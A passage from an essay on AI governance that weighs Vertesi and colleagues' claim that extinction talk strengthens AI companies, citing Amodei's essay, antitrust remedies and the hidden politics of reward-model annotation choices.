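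Vertesi and colleagues argue that talk of extinction makes AI companies look best placed to prevent it. They also cite Sam Altman's 2023 request that Congress create an agency to license AI developers. Established companies that help write such rules can use them to keep out competitors. Vertesi and colleagues would put more effort into taxing capital gains, enforcing antitrust law and closing tax loopholes.

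Amodei's September essay partly fits their account. As Anthropic's chief executive, he warned of danger and proposed safeguards that his own company could meet. The public discussed evaluators' badges and laptops while investors prepared to buy shares in Anthropic. Critics who spent that month on the details of evaluation had less time to ask who would own the company and what it would do with the money.

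But the theory explains too much. Under it, people can help the companies by supporting regulation, criticising biased algorithms or consulting the communities that AI affects. If nearly every response can help the companies, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Vertesi and colleagues could strengthen it by comparing places or periods in which public debate focused on different issues, and checking whether the companies gained more power in some than in others.

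A danger can be both real and commercially useful. The attack on Hugging Face happened, whichever company benefited from the discussion that followed. The proposed remedies also have political drawbacks. Stronger antitrust enforcement might weaken the largest companies, but it could also stop them from agreeing to slow down. The consumers' lawsuit of 18 September is trying to block such an agreement.

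The technical framing probably explains only a small part of frontier AI companies' power. These companies have money, computers, skilled staff and customers, and few laws limit how fast they may develop AI. All of this would still be true if every alignment paper discussed democracy.

The claim does hold for decisions that look too technical to interest outsiders. Engineers choose which annotators to hire, which answers to compare and how to combine the ratings, and each choice can favour one group over another. A legislator who would object to a law that ignored poorer students may never hear about a reward model that does the same.

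Companies could let outsiders examine these decisions without giving up control of their models. They could publish where their annotators come from, how they select the answers to compare and which rule they use to combine the ratings. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are supposed to examine how it trains its models, so they could check this information and report where a different rule would have favoured a different group.
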